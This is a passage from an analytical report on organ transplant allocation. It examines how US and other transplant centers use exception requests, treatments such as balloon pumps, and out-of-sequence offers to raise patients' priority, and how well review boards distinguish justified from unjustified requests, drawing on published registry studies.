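Transplant doctors have some advantages over the experts in these studies. They may follow a patient for months, while a bail judge reads a report. Several of the liver diagnoses that now earn automatic exceptions are also close to true "broken-leg" cases, in which the expert knows a decisive fact that the model leaves out.

But most of the experts in these other fields had no personal stake in the ranking. An emergency doctor who hospitalizes one patient doesn't usually have to send another home, and bail judges are not supposed to take a defendant's side. The care-management program had limited places, but the doctors were not competing with rival hospitals for them. These studies mostly measure what experts add when they are trying to be accurate. A transplant center that requests an exception is also trying to get an organ for its own patient,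 so its requests are likely to be less informative than its doctors' private opinions.

Outside pressure can change overrides without improving them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual practice soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed. The judges presumably knew as much about each defendant as usual, but had a different reason for deciding.

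Researchers could apply the matched-pair test to exceptions by finding two liver candidates with identical blood tests, only one of whom has an exception, and seeing who dies first. But the test assumes that the expert's decision does not affect the outcome, and an exception can affect it by getting the patient a liver sooner. Researchers would need to use the doctor's opinion from before anyone acted on it, or correct for the transplants. The closest evidence is the adjusted comparison of heart patients by Golbus and colleagues, which found no significant sign of hidden risk among those with exceptions.

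Competition would also make the test less sensitive. If centers request an exception for nearly every patient who might get one, both patients in most pairs will have a request, and those pairs won't show which patient the doctors were more worried about. A review board has the same difficulty when every request describes an urgent case.

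## How often is discretion used strategically or inconsistently?

A hospital uses discretion *strategically* when it treats, lists or describes a patient differently to gain an advantage for itself or the patient under the allocation rules. Discretion is *inconsistent* when similar patients get different priority because they are at different hospitals or because different people reviewed their requests.

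Strategic and inconsistent uses of discretion can occur separately. If every center put every borderline heart patient on a pump to raise the patient's priority, the centers would be acting strategically but treating similar patients the same way. If two cardiologists honestly disagree about when a patient needs a pump, similar patients will get different priority even though neither doctor is seeking an advantage.

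Registry data don't show what doctors intended, so researchers look for strategic use in how practice responds to rewards. If doctors are responding to the rules, a treatment should become more common when it starts to earn patients priority, even though the patients are no sicker. The change should be larger where there is more to gain and absent at hospitals with nothing to gain. To find inconsistency, researchers compare how different centers handle similar patients, but it is hard to show that the patients really are similar.

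### Balloon pumps after the 2018 heart rules

In October 2018, having a balloon pump became one way to qualify for status 2 on the US heart transplant waiting list. The share of recipients who had one before their transplant then rose from 7.0% to 24.9%, according to *Intra-Aortic Balloon Pump Bridging to Heart Transplantation* by Huckaby, Seese and colleagues, as cited by Anagnostides and colleagues.

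The increase probably overstates how much doctors changed their behavior, because it is measured only among patients who received a heart. Suppose 100 patients are waiting, 10 of them on balloon pumps, and 30 hearts become available. About 3 of the 30 recipients will have a pump if pumps don't affect priority, but 10 will if patients with pumps go first. The share of recipients with pumps rises from 10% to 33%, even though no doctor has changed a patient's treatment.

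Data on patients joining the list avoid this problem. In *Transplant Center Practices and the Survival Benefit of Organ Transplantation*, Parker (2021) compared 4,472 adults who joined between December 2016 and February 2018 with 4,498 who joined in the same months two years later. He used the treatments and measurements on the earlier group's forms to sort them into the new tiers, and found that 7.0% would have entered status 1 or 2. In the later group, 25.5% did. The number who qualified with a balloon pump rose from 99 to 462. The later patients were slightly more impaired, but the two groups were otherwise much alike.

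Some of the gap comes from the method, because Parker placed earlier patients with top-tier exceptions in status 3, so the expected 7.0% includes no exceptions. But even without the 406 exceptions in the later group, about 16% of those patients entered the top two tiers, more than twice the expected share.

Doctors also had medical reasons to use more pumps. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, a review of the treatments that keep patients alive until a transplant, notes that balloon pumps are easy to use. Doctors can insert them through an artery near the shoulder, which lets patients walk and exercise while they wait. The need for pumps may have grown too. According to *Percutaneous Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support as a Bridge to Heart Transplantation*, cases of cardiogenic shock not caused by a heart attack tripled in a decade. (In cardiogenic shock, the heart pumps too little blood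 to keep the other organs working.)

These reasons should have applied at every hospital that treats such patients. But a study summarized in CTSNet's *Use of Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support for Management of Cardiogenic Shock* found that, after the rules changed, the share of patients admitted with shock due to heart failure who were on mechanical support rose from 25% to 43% at transplant centers and stayed the same at other hospitals.

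This comparison is the best evidence that the rules themselves caused much of the increase. It doesn't rule out that other hospitals started sending their sickest patients to transplant centers once a pump could get them a heart quickly. It also doesn't show how many of the extra pumps were unnecessary. Some patients may have needed one all along, and the new rule may have settled a close decision.

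Outcomes after transplant don't settle that question either. *Analysis of the revised heart allocation policy* found that 7.0% of recipients with balloon pumps died within 180 days under the new rules, compared with 5.4% before, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients who never needed a pump would probably do well too. The same study found that deaths on the waiting list fell after the reform, so the new rules may have helped patients overall even if centers gamed them.

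Since then, doctors have increasingly used the Impella, a small pump that sits inside the heart. *The changing landscape of temporary mechanical circulatory support* (2026) reports that its use rose dramatically between 2019 and 2024, with no change in survival 90 days after transplant. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that the same incentive exists with the newer device.

### Intensive care before MELD

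The liver rules provide a test in the opposite direction, because in 2002 the United States removed a reward for placing patients in intensive care. Until the end of that February, liver patients in intensive care ranked ahead of all others in the same area. MELD, a score based on blood tests, then replaced this system. Snyder's *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* compares the year before the change with the year after.

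The share of liver recipients who came from intensive care fell from 24.4% to 13.4%, even though recipients were getting sicker, with their average MELD score rising from 18.3 to 20.0. Part of the fall was automatic, because patients in intensive care no longer had first priority for livers. Comparing areas that have one transplant center with areas that have several is therefore more informative.

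| Transplant centers in the area | Recipients from intensive care, before | After | Average MELD score of those recipients, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 13.8% | 10.4% | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Several | 26.8% | 14.1% | 26.0 | 31.3 |

Before the reform, the share of recipients who came from intensive care was nearly twice as high in areas with competing centers, and those intensive-care recipients were less sick. Both differences largely disappeared after the reform. Each additional center in an area was associated with a further drop of about 3.6 percentage points in the intensive-care share. This pattern held when Snyder accounted for the scarcity of livers, the number of transplants and local trends.

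The table allows a rough estimate of how common the practice was. If the areas with one center show what would have happened without competition, the drop in the other areas was about 9 points larger than expected, which is about a third of the recipients in those areas who had come from intensive care. Snyder cautions that the study cannot prove that competition caused the difference, since areas with several centers may differ in other ways.

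In Chicago, where several centers competed, some patients whom the University of Illinois had listed as being in intensive care spent weekends at home, and one was having dinner in a restaurant when a liver became available, according to press reports that Snyder quotes. Medicare, the federal insurance program, fined the university $2 million.

Yet Snyder found no sign that livers went to healthier patients as a result. If competing centers had been moving healthier patients ahead of sicker ones, the average recipient in those areas should have become noticeably sicker once the reform stopped the practice. But the average MELD score rose no more there than elsewhere. Patients received unnecessary intensive care, but it seems that each center gave it to its own sickest patients, so the centers' efforts largely canceled out. This resembles the two-center game described earlier, in which both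 centers use pumps and neither gains.

A patient at a center that refused to use discretion strategically may still have lost a liver to an equally sick patient elsewhere, and this would not have changed the average MELD score.

*Does competition for transplantable hearts encourage 'gaming' of the waiting list?* (Scanlon, Hollenbeak and colleagues, 2004) found that heart transplant centers facing more competition listed more patients in the most severe category. After stricter criteria took effect in 1999, the link was no longer statistically significant. The study used aggregate data, so it could not show whether the patients in that category were less sick.

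### False data in Germany

The German scandal mentioned earlier came to light in 2012. Investigators found that doctors at several hospitals, including the university hospital in Göttingen, had falsified data about liver patients to move them up the transplant waiting list. One method was to report dialysis that never took place. Germany was already using MELD, so a false report could raise a patient's score.

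The motive is much clearer here than with balloon pumps, because no medical reason could justify reporting a treatment that a patient never had. The case shows that an objective formula is only as reliable as the data hospitals enter, though a scandal at a few hospitals is weak evidence of how often doctors falsify data elsewhere. This kind of fraud is also much easier to detect, because an auditor can ask for the dialysis records instead of having to judge whether a pump was necessary.

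### Ratings and reporting deadlines

Centers may also use their discretion to protect their published ratings. The reporting periods for heart programs close in April and October. A center worried about its rating could put off risky transplants until a new period begins, when it would have more time to make up for a failure.

Anagnostides and colleagues looked for this in data on adult heart transplants from 2010 to 2024. They found that the number of transplants and the share of offers that centers accepted both rose in May, just after the April deadline. The increases were statistically significant but small in absolute terms, and centers accepted fewer than 1% of offers throughout the year.

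Anagnostides and colleagues say that a more rigorous analysis would be needed to attribute the rise in May to the deadline. The supply of hearts varies with the seasons, partly because more people die of strokes in cold weather, and hospitals have fewer surgeons available during holidays. A center that held back before April should also hold back before October, but the paper describes the pattern only for the spring. It would also help to know whether the extra transplants in May were riskier than usual, as the explanation implies.

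Liver programs may have responded to ratings in a more harmful way. HCPLive's *Study charges liver transplant centers with letting sickest die* describes research on patients whom centers removed from the waiting list because they had become too sick. The number of these removals jumped by 16% when a federal policy on transplant outcomes took effect, and kept growing by 3% a year. About 80% of the patients died within two weeks of removal, so they were extremely ill, but this doesn't show whether a transplant would have been futile. If the increase was a response to the policy, centers used their discretion against some of the patients who needed a liver most urgently.

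### The growth of heart exceptions

The 2018 heart reform aimed partly to reduce exception requests by replacing three tiers with six, which was meant to let more patients fit the standard criteria. Exception requests increased instead. In *Increase in Exception and Extension Requests for Higher-Urgency Patients*, Golbus, Ahn and colleagues (2022) compared the 32 months on either side of the change.

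| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates listed by exception | 1.7% | 13.8% |
| Recipients transplanted by exception | 7.2% | 33.8% |
| Recipients transplanted after an extension of their status | 33.5% | 21.7% |

Status 2 accounted for most of the growth in exceptions. After the reform, more than a fifth of all recipients got their heart with a status 2 exception. Extensions, which let a patient keep a status beyond its normal term, became less common, so some of the new exceptions may have replaced extension requests.

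Exceptions have since become a routine way to gain priority. Fatma and colleagues cite a count of 26,300 candidates between October 2018 and September 2024. Of these, 38.6% used an exception request at some point, and that share rose over time.

Strategic behavior is one explanation, but the reform also left many patients without the priority they would previously have received. When Parker applied the new criteria to people who had received hearts in the old top tier between 2006 and 2015, 31% dropped to status 4 because their measurements did not meet the new definition of shock. A doctor who believed the new cutoff was too strict could honestly request an exception for such a patient, but a center that wanted to keep getting hearts at its old rate would have made the same request.

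The death rates described earlier fit a mixture of the two. On average, patients with status 2 exceptions were less sick than other status 2 patients but sicker than patients in the tier below, which is hard to explain if centers were simply requesting exceptions regardless of medical need.

Exceptions for children awaiting heart transplants also became more common after the 2016 reform. Robinson, Mahle and Davies (2017), in *Increasing Use of Exceptions after Changes to Pediatric Heart Allocation*, suspected that these exceptions had limited transplants for other children in the top tier. Both reforms tightened the criteria for the most valuable status but still allowed exceptions.

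### Differences between centers and regions

Centers differ widely in how often they request exceptions. *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,369 adults who joined the heart transplant waiting list between October 2018 and May 2025. The share with an exception request ranged from 0% at some centers to 100% at others, with a median of 25.9%.

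Some heart programs are so small that chance alone will produce some centers at 0% and a few at 100%, so these extremes are weaker evidence of inconsistency than they look. For example, if a center lists three patients and each has a 38% chance of needing a request, it will make no requests 24% of the time and request exceptions for all three 5% of the time.

To deal with this, Parker's study leaves out centers that listed fewer than 10 patients a year and adjusts for patients' age, diagnosis, kidney function, heart measurements and other characteristics. It covers all listings in the top two tiers, including those by exception. After the reform, the adjusted share of listings in these tiers still ranged from 7.6% to 62.4% across centers. Half of the centers fell between 20.0% and 32.5%, a much narrower range but still a wide one for a decision that strongly affects who gets a heart.

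In the same data, top-tier listings after the reform were significantly higher than expected at 91 of the 96 centers, so the response was not confined to a few aggressive ones. The increase ranged from 4.8 to 50.4 percentage points. Unlike Snyder, Parker found no significant link between the increase and the number of competing centers nearby. That may be because the 2018 rules let hearts travel much farther, so a center's rivals were no longer mainly local. The increase was largest in areas where patients in the old top tier had been most likely to get a heart, which fits the idea that centers respond to how much a high status improves a patient's chances.

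Centers already differed before 2018. Parker grouped heart programs by how much a transplant added to their recipients' expected five-year survival. The programs with the lowest benefit more often used balloon pumps or high-dose drugs in patients who did not meet the measured criteria for shock (31% of recipients, against 25% at the programs with the highest benefit). They also cited a complication of an implanted device almost twice as often to justify top priority. Survival after transplant was about the same in both groups. The benefit differed mostly because the highest-benefit programs chose patients who were more likely to die without a transplant.

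The regional boards that review heart exception requests differ less than the centers that submit them. Ahn and colleagues found that approval rates ranged from 94.5% in one region to 97.9% in another. A request was more than twice as likely to fail in the stricter region, but failure was rare everywhere. Before 2019, regional boards also reviewed liver exception requests in the US, and their denial rates differed significantly too.

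Inconsistency can arise even when no center is seeking an advantage. In a Canadian survey described in *Evaluation and management of primary sclerosing cholangitis patients awaiting liver transplantation*, four of five provinces gave extra points to liver patients with repeated bile duct infections, but only Ontario had specific criteria for giving points for itching that no treatment relieves. Two patients with the same disease and symptoms can have different prospects because provincial authorities made different choices.

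### Race, sex and insurance

There is less evidence of differences between groups of patients, and it is more mixed. In Parker's adjusted analysis, which combined the periods before and after the reform, women were about as likely as men to enter the heart list in one of the top two tiers. Black patients were somewhat less likely than White patients to do so, but the difference could be due to chance. Differences by insurance were larger. Compared with patients who had private insurance, the odds of a high-priority listing were about 24% lower for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, and about 23% lower for patients on Medicare.

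The insurance gap is worrying because it remains after adjusting for heart measurements, education and employment. It could mean that centers make less effort for patients with public insurance, or that these patients reach the hospital at a different stage of illness. The analysis covers only patients who were on the list, so it cannot show whether insurance affected who was listed.

In data from Ahn and colleagues, men with exception requests were slightly more likely than women to have at least one denied (about 8.4% versus 6.7%). There was no significant difference by race. The figures for men and women are unadjusted, and patients with denials more often had durable implanted pumps and type O blood, so the gap may not come from boards treating men and women differently.

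Exceptions may correct some disparities. *Status Exception Use in the New Seven-Tiered Heart Allocation System* (Plana, Kanelidis and colleagues, 2022) reports that patients with congenital heart disease or abnormal deposits in the heart muscle may not meet the standard measurements, which leads to more exceptions. Such deposits and inherited heart muscle diseases were both more common among African American patients. If a rule fits these diseases badly, equal rates of exceptions across racial groups would leave some Black patients with too little priority. Fatma and colleagues found that Black patients made up 34% of status 1 patients with exceptions and 25% of those without, but the difference in racial makeup was not statistically significant.

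### Could different patients explain the variation?

Centers accused of inconsistency usually reply that their patients are different. A large referral hospital may get patients whom others have turned away, and a hospital known for treating congenital heart disease has good reason to request more exceptions. Parker's adjustment includes diagnosis and the main heart measurements but cannot include everything a doctor knew, so some of the remaining variation between centers probably reflects real differences in need, though nobody can say how much.

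Differences in patients are a weaker explanation for changes over time. Parker compared the same 96 centers before and after the reform, and their patients barely changed, so patient differences cannot plausibly explain why top-tier listings more than tripled within two years. They also don't explain why pump use rose at transplant centers but stayed level at other hospitals.

The evidence on whether centers use discretion strategically for livers is mixed. Voss, Gilroy and colleagues, in *Geographic Variation in Listing Practices*, found that centers' listing practices varied with the number of transplant programs and doctors in the area. The local death rate from liver disease, a rough measure of need, was not associated with how many patients centers listed at low MELD scores. They suspect that competition between centers explains this pattern. But *Fair is fair* cites a study of nearly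 79,000 patients between 2005 and 2012 in which exception points were most common in the regions where livers were least scarce. If centers mainly used exceptions to compete for scarce livers, exceptions should have been most common where livers were scarcest. Most likely, regions simply had different habits.

### Gaming without exceptions

Abolishing exceptions would not end strategic behavior, since several of the clearest examples did not involve them. Intensive care, balloon pumps and dialysis all gave patients priority under the standard criteria, and a patient's rank followed automatically once the hospital had entered the data.

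Closing the exception route could encourage more doctors to raise patients' priority through treatment instead. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* looked at patients with stiff, thickened or malformed hearts, whom the 2018 rules usually place in status 4. At transplant, they tended to be in status 2, apparently because they had received balloon pumps rather than exceptions for their diseases. Such treatments don't generally help these patients, so an exception would have been better.

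Changing the inputs has worked better. Once intensive care no longer raised a patient's priority under MELD, competing centers used it much less and reserved it for sicker patients. Blood tests are harder to manipulate than a decision to admit a patient to intensive care, although the German case shows that doctors can still falsify what they report about dialysis. The heart statuses still give patients higher priority for treatments that doctors choose. How much exception requests add to the distortion depends on the boards that review them, but about a quarter of patients with requests receive a heart before the board has reviewed their case.

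## Can review boards tell justified exceptions from unjustified ones?

To limit exceptions to the patients who need them, a review board has to recognize an unjustified request and stop it before the patient receives an organ. In the United States, a board has to approve a liver request before the patient gains priority, while an adult heart request takes effect immediately and a regional board reviews it afterward.

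### Two review procedures

In the process Ahn and colleagues describe, a request for a heart exception takes a median of 3 days to reach the regional board. One member then has up to 3 days to vote, and if that member doesn't, an alternate gets 4 more. The rest of the board votes after that, the majority decides, and the chair breaks ties. A center that loses can appeal to the board and then to OPTN's heart committee, and its patient keeps the higher status throughout. The process can therefore take longer than the 7 days a status 1 exception lasts.

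Liver exception requests also used to go to 11 regional boards, most of which had their own unofficial criteria. Robbins Callahan (2017), in *Proposal to Establish a National Liver Review Board*, reported that regional approval rates in one year ranged from 75.8% to 93.5%. In May 2019, a national board replaced the regional boards. It has separate panels for adult liver cancer, other adult diagnoses and children.

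Under the 2017 plan, five randomly chosen panel members would vote on each request that a computer had not approved, and four had to agree. A center could first appeal to the same five members, who would check whether it had supplied the information they wanted. It could then appeal to a nine-member appeals team and finally to OPTN's liver committee. Under OPTN's *National Liver Review Board Operational Guidelines* (2020), reviewers follow the written policy and guidance. If there is no specific guidance, they compare the patient's urgency with that of other patients with the same score.

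| | Adult hearts | Livers |
|---|---|---|
| When priority rises | When the center submits the request | When the request succeeds |
| Who decides | A regional board, by majority vote | A computer, or reviewers from a national specialist panel |
| Priority during an appeal of a first request | The higher status | The ordinary score |
| When the center must renew | After 7 days in status 1 | Every 90 days |

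### Hearts transplanted before the board decides

In *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests*, Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) studied 21,596 exception requests for 8,269 adult heart transplant candidates between October 2018 and December 2023. The boards approved 96.9% of the requests. But 25.2% of the patients received a heart before the board had received the form, including 115 whose requests it later denied. Of the 67 who received a heart in status 2 this way, 32 would otherwise have been in status 4 and 19 in status 6.

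If those 115 patients had kept their ordinary status, the hearts they received could have been offered to 7,381 other candidates first. Within six weeks, 117 of those candidates (1.6%) died or became too sick for a transplant.

The denied exceptions did not cause all 117 of these outcomes. Only 115 hearts were involved, and each could have gone to only one person. If those hearts had gone to skipped candidates chosen at random, about two would have gone to people who otherwise died or became too sick within six weeks. The true number could be higher, since the candidates next in line were probably sicker than average. But their surgeons might have refused the heart, and the 115 patients who did receive one would have faced risks while waiting longer.

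Using data through May 2025, Ahn and colleagues found the same approval rate and a slightly higher share of patients (26.1%) who received a heart before the form arrived. The number of such transplants has risen over time. If the board decided three days after the form arrived, about 43% of patients would already have had their transplant.

When a center transplants a patient under an exception request that a review board later denies, the center is reported to OPTN's heart committee and may be referred to a committee that can put programs on probation. Ahn and colleagues found no public data on whether anyone investigated these cases.

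Ahn and colleagues want boards to review heart requests before granting them, as the liver system does. They argue that few patients would be unable to wait for a vote. In the longer study, 196 of the 11,508 patients, or 1.7%, died or became too sick for a transplant before the estimated decision date.

However, that figure is low partly because so many patients had already received hearts. If the 4,995 who had a transplant before that date had instead faced the same risk as the rest, about 3%, another 150 would have died or become too sick over six and a half years. This is probably an overestimate, because they had already survived part of the period and some would have received hearts at their ordinary status. The hearts they did not receive would also have gone to other patients and saved some of them. Still, reviewing requests first harms some patients, and the harm grows with each day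 of delay. Getting the form to the board within hours instead of three days would reduce it.

By December 2025, OPTN's *Heart Transplantation Committee* (2025) was planning a project to modify the exception policy and change how the heart boards work.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

We can't tell from a 97% approval rate alone whether a review board is receiving almost entirely justified requests or approving almost any request it gets.

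Suppose that 60 of every 100 requests are justified. A lenient board approves 98% of the justified requests and 95% of the unjustified ones, so it approves about 97% overall, like the heart boards. A strict board approves 90% of the justified requests and 30% of the unjustified ones. The last row of the table assumes, as in an earlier example, that a justified exception gains 2 life-years and an unjustified one loses 1.

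| Per 100 requests | No review | Lenient board | Strict board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified requests approved | 60 | 58.8 | 54 |
| Unjustified requests approved | 40 | 38 | 12 |
| Share of approvals that are justified | 60% | 61% | 82% |
| Justified requests denied | 0 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Net life-years gained | 80 | 79.6 | 96 |

The lenient board does slightly worse than no board. It stops two unjustified requests, which saves 2 life-years, but it also denies justified requests that would have gained 2.4.

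The strict board does better overall, but it turns away six patients whom the model misjudged, five times as many as the lenient board. About one in six of its denials is a mistake. It denies 26 more unjustified requests than the lenient board, and 4.8 more justified ones. The strict board is therefore the better choice unless granting a justified exception does more than about 5.4 times as much good as granting an unjustified one does harm. The ratio could be that high for a rare disease that will soon kill the patient.

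Even a strict board blocks fewer unjustified requests when it reviews them late. If a quarter of patients received organs before the board voted, 10 of the 40 unjustified requests would succeed regardless of its decision, and it would approve 9 of the other 30. The justified share of successful requests would fall from 82% to about 74%.

In practice, heart transplant review boards seem to distinguish only slightly between patients. Ahn and colleagues compared patients' scores on the US-CRS, the risk score for heart transplant candidates. The median was 39 for patients whose exception requests were all approved and 36 for those with at least one denial. The scores reflect patients' condition when they joined the waiting list, not any later decline.

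The denied requests weren't obviously unjustified either. Patients who received hearts on status 2 requests that boards later denied had a median score of 40, so about half reached the level that Fatma and colleagues considered high enough for an exception in the top two tiers. The boards may have been right to deny these requests for other reasons, but we can't assume that every denied patient had a low risk of dying.

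### After the National Liver Review Board

Ahn, Kwong and colleagues (2024) found that the share of adult liver candidates with an exception outside the standard criteria fell from 21.5% to 12.8% after the national board took over. Foutz (2022), in *National Liver Review Board Two Year Post-Acuity Implementation Report*, compared the last two years of the regional boards with two years under the national one. The report's approval and denial rates include requests that the computer approved.

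| | Regional boards, 2017–2019 | National board, 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First requests | 12,491 | 10,083 |
| First requests approved | 88.2% | 80.9% |
| First requests denied | 6.3% | 16.1% |
| Median time to a decision | 5.0 days | 3.7 days |
| Scores granted because reviewers missed the deadline | 323 | 8 |
| Adult recipients with exceptions for conditions other than liver cancer | 12.3% | 4.2% |

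Centers also made fewer requests. At the old approval rate, the drop to 10,083 requests would have reduced approvals by about 2,120. Approvals actually fell by about 2,850, so roughly three-quarters of the decline came from fewer requests and a quarter from a lower approval rate.

Centers may have stopped submitting requests they expected to lose. But they also had less to gain from an exception, however good the reviewers were. Under the old rules, many standard exceptions started at 22 points and rose every three months, while the new rules tied the score to the median at transplant. The COVID-19 pandemic also began soon after the start of the second period, and OPTN had just changed how far livers could travel, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the board.

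Foutz also counted patients who died or became too sick for a transplant, per 100 years of waiting.

| Patients | Regional boards | National board |
|---|---|---|
| No exception | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| Liver cancer exception | 17.9 | 17.3 |
| Other exception | 13.9 | 18.1 |

The rise among patients with other exceptions more likely happened because the board and the centers had become more selective, so the patients who still got exceptions were sicker. A failure is less likely because these patients were also receiving transplants faster than before. Schumacher (2025), in *Median MELD at Transplant Around the Donor Hospital Two-Year Monitoring Report*, found that the rates for all three groups were still close in 2022–2024, between 17.5 and 17.9.

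Similar overall rates don't show that the exceptions were the right size, because patients with exceptions have higher priority than their blood tests would give them. The guidelines call for comparing them with other patients at the same score. Among patients with scores of 29 to 32 in Foutz's data for the national board, those without an exception died or became too sick for a transplant at about seven times the rate of those with an exception for a condition other than liver cancer. Some of those exceptions were for harms other than death, but the gap is very large.

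The panels also differ in how often they approve requests. In Schumacher's figures for 2022–2024, reviewers approved 82.7% of first requests for adult liver cancer, 67.0% of those for children and 52.1% of those for other adult diagnoses. Including renewals, the three panels together approved about 77% of the requests they reviewed, far below the 96.9% for hearts. But the liver reviewers see harder cases, because the computer has already approved many of the clear ones.

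### Children's hearts and written guidance

Exception requests for children awaiting heart transplants used to go to regional boards made up mostly of clinicians who treated adults. In June 2021, OPTN replaced these boards with a national one, designed so that each request goes to a randomly assigned group of specialists in children's heart transplants.

*Utilization of Exception Requests After Implementation of the National Heart Review Board* covers 591 requests made to the new board by January 2023. The board approved 91% of them, although only 55% followed OPTN's written guidance. Following the guidance had very different effects in the two upper tiers.

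| Requested tier | Approved if the request followed guidance | Approved if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, the most urgent | 97% | 62% |
| 1B | 98% | 95% |

Reviewers distinguished between requests in the top tier, where the guidance covered all four main groups of diagnoses. In the tier below, 1B, they approved nearly everything. There was no 1B guidance for children with weakened, thickened or stiff heart muscle, yet the board approved 95% of the 1B requests made for them.

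The same paper cites research by Wright and colleagues, who found that centers differed less in their use of 1A exceptions after the national board began, but that regional differences persisted for 1B. Together, the two studies suggest that a national panel is most consistent where it has specific guidance. But consistent decisions can still be inaccurate. If the guidance favors children whose need is not especially urgent, every reviewer can follow it and still rank them too high. As noted earlier, children with exceptions in recent years were much less likely to die or deteriorate than those who met the standard criteria.

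### Automatic approval by fixed criteria

When a patient meets the written criteria for a liver exception, the computer grants it only if the center accepts the standard score. If the center wants more points, the request goes to human reviewers. According to Schumacher, the computer approved about 30% of first requests and 84% of renewals in 2022–2024.

This removes work that required little judgment. Robbins Callahan reported that before 2019, regional board chairs approved over 1,000 requests a year simply because the patients met the criteria. The boards also reviewed an estimated 800 renewals a year only because a center had once missed a deadline.

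Automatic approval also treats patients with the same recorded facts alike, which even a good panel cannot guarantee. If each of five reviewers independently has an 80% chance of supporting a request, and approval requires four votes, the request will pass about 74% of the time. Two patients with the same recorded facts would then get different decisions about 39% of the time.

The drawback is that easier approval may encourage more requests. Scott Biggins, who chairs OPTN's liver committee, told UPMC that an efficient system lets centers "more freely advocate" for exceptions. This helps patients whose centers would not otherwise have asked, but it can also lead to more requests for patients who don't need the priority. Someone still has to audit the facts that centers enter.

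The study of children's hearts proposes making more of these cases automatic. If the board almost always approves a type of request that follows the guidance, such as one for a 5-kilogram baby who has a weak heart and is on high-dose drugs, OPTN could add it to the standard criteria. Exceptions would then be only for unusual patients.

### What happens to patients after a denial

If a board denies the right requests, the patients it turns down should generally do no worse than others with similar priority. The liver data raise some doubt about whether boards achieve this. Patients whose first request was denied died or became too sick for a transplant at a rate of 10.0 per 100 patient-years of waiting under the regional boards and 20.1 under the national board.

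Chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the change. There were 18 such events in the first period and 64 in the second, which gives a ratio of about 2.0 (95% confidence interval roughly 1.2 to 3.4). Foutz calls the change statistically insignificant because the two confidence intervals overlap, but intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. The national board may have denied more patients who were in real danger, as one would expect from stricter review, although the pandemic may have contributed.

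Another possible explanation is that reviewers deny liver requests for opposite reasons. Some patients are not urgent enough to need extra priority, while others have a cancer so aggressive that a transplant is unlikely to cure them. Patients with such aggressive cancers will often die after a denial, even if the decision was correct.

The 2026 analysis of liver cancer requests described earlier fits this explanation. Patients whose requests were denied had much higher levels of a blood marker for the cancer, slightly more tumors on average (1.1 against 1.0) and larger ones (0.8 against 0.6 centimeters), according to UPMC. Britain has a similar pattern at an earlier stage, when a national panel decides whether unusual patients may join the liver list. *The UK National Appeals Panel Safely Extends Access to Liver Transplantation* reports that the panel declined 13.7% of adult appeals, and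 that most of the declined appeals involved cancers with a poor outlook.

Other denials have little to do with whether the patient deserves priority. Foutz, Martinez and colleagues (2021), in *The Pediatric National Liver Review Board*, found that nearly all denied requests for children asked for too many points, gave too little information, or both. A child whose center asked for too many points might well have deserved a smaller increase, and one whose center gave too little information might have had a strong case that was badly described. This puts patients at a disadvantage if their doctors have less practice writing requests.

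Centers often win approval after a denial. The national board approved 56% of new liver requests submitted after an earlier denial, compared with 67% under the regional boards. For adult hearts, Ahn and colleagues cite research showing that most denials end in approval on appeal. These approvals may mean that centers supplied missing evidence or that asking again improves the odds. Researchers would need to know what changed between the two requests to tell which explanation is right.

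They would also need to follow denied patients grouped by the reason for denial. The board would be too strict if patients judged not urgent enough often died waiting, but deaths among patients with aggressive cancers would not alone be much evidence that it was right or wrong. The 2026 cancer analysis compares tumors at the time of the request but not later outcomes. Some denied patients may still have had a transplant, since UPMC offers some of them part of a living donor's liver.

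## Does skipping the list save organs?

A review board votes on exception requests, though sometimes too late. When an OPO skips candidates on the match run, no board votes on the decision, and the patients it passes over may never find out that there was an organ for them. OPOs say they skip candidates to save organs that would otherwise go to waste. If they are right, skipping changes who gets a transplant, as exceptions do, but also increases the number of transplants.

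### Why OPOs skip candidates

A kidney deteriorates in cold storage while the OPO works down the match run. If ten centers each take an hour to refuse it, the eleventh is offered a kidney ten hours older. An OPO that knows which center accepts kidneys like this one can call that center straight away. The center can then give the kidney to any of its patients, whatever their rank.

Many offers made in list order are unlikely to be accepted. HRSA (2025) quotes a Los Angeles member of OPTN's kidney committee who routinely gets offers of kidneys from places like Minnesota for the patients at the top of the center's list. The member sees no reason to give those patients a kidney that centers near the donor didn't want, but has to decline it for them before reaching a patient it might suit.

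Skipping the list was rare until recently. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) reports that about one transplanted organ in 45 was out of sequence in 2018 and nearly one in five in 2024. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) counts 328 out-of-sequence kidney transplants in 2020 and 4,595 in 2024, or 22.6% of that year's kidney transplants from deceased donors.

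*The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions* mentions two changes that came at about the same time and may explain the rise. New rules spread kidney offers over wider areas, and regulators revised their measures of OPO performance, which now include how many recovered organs are transplanted. An OPO therefore has its own reason to place a kidney quickly, and it loses nothing when the kidney goes to someone lower on the list.

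Both sides cite the growing number of unused organs. AOPO's *U.S. Organ Procurement Organizations Achieve Record Organs Recovered and Transplanted in 2024*, from the OPOs' trade association, reports that 9,266 recovered kidneys went unused in 2024, 83% more than five years earlier. It presents skipping as one way to reduce the waste. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*, however, reports that non-use has risen as skipping has become more common.

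The two trends alone can't show whether skipping the list saves organs. Suppose the number of hard-to-place kidneys doubles from 100 one year to 200 the next, and half of them would go unused if OPOs never skipped anyone. If skipping starts in the second year and saves 20 kidneys, the number unused still rises from 50 to 80.

### Two kidneys from one donor

Yu and colleagues made a better comparison, using 4,313 donors from 2020 to 2024 who each had one kidney go to a patient in sequence and the other out of sequence. The two kidneys share the donor's age, medical history and cause of death. If those facts had made the kidneys impossible to place in sequence, neither should have been placed that way.

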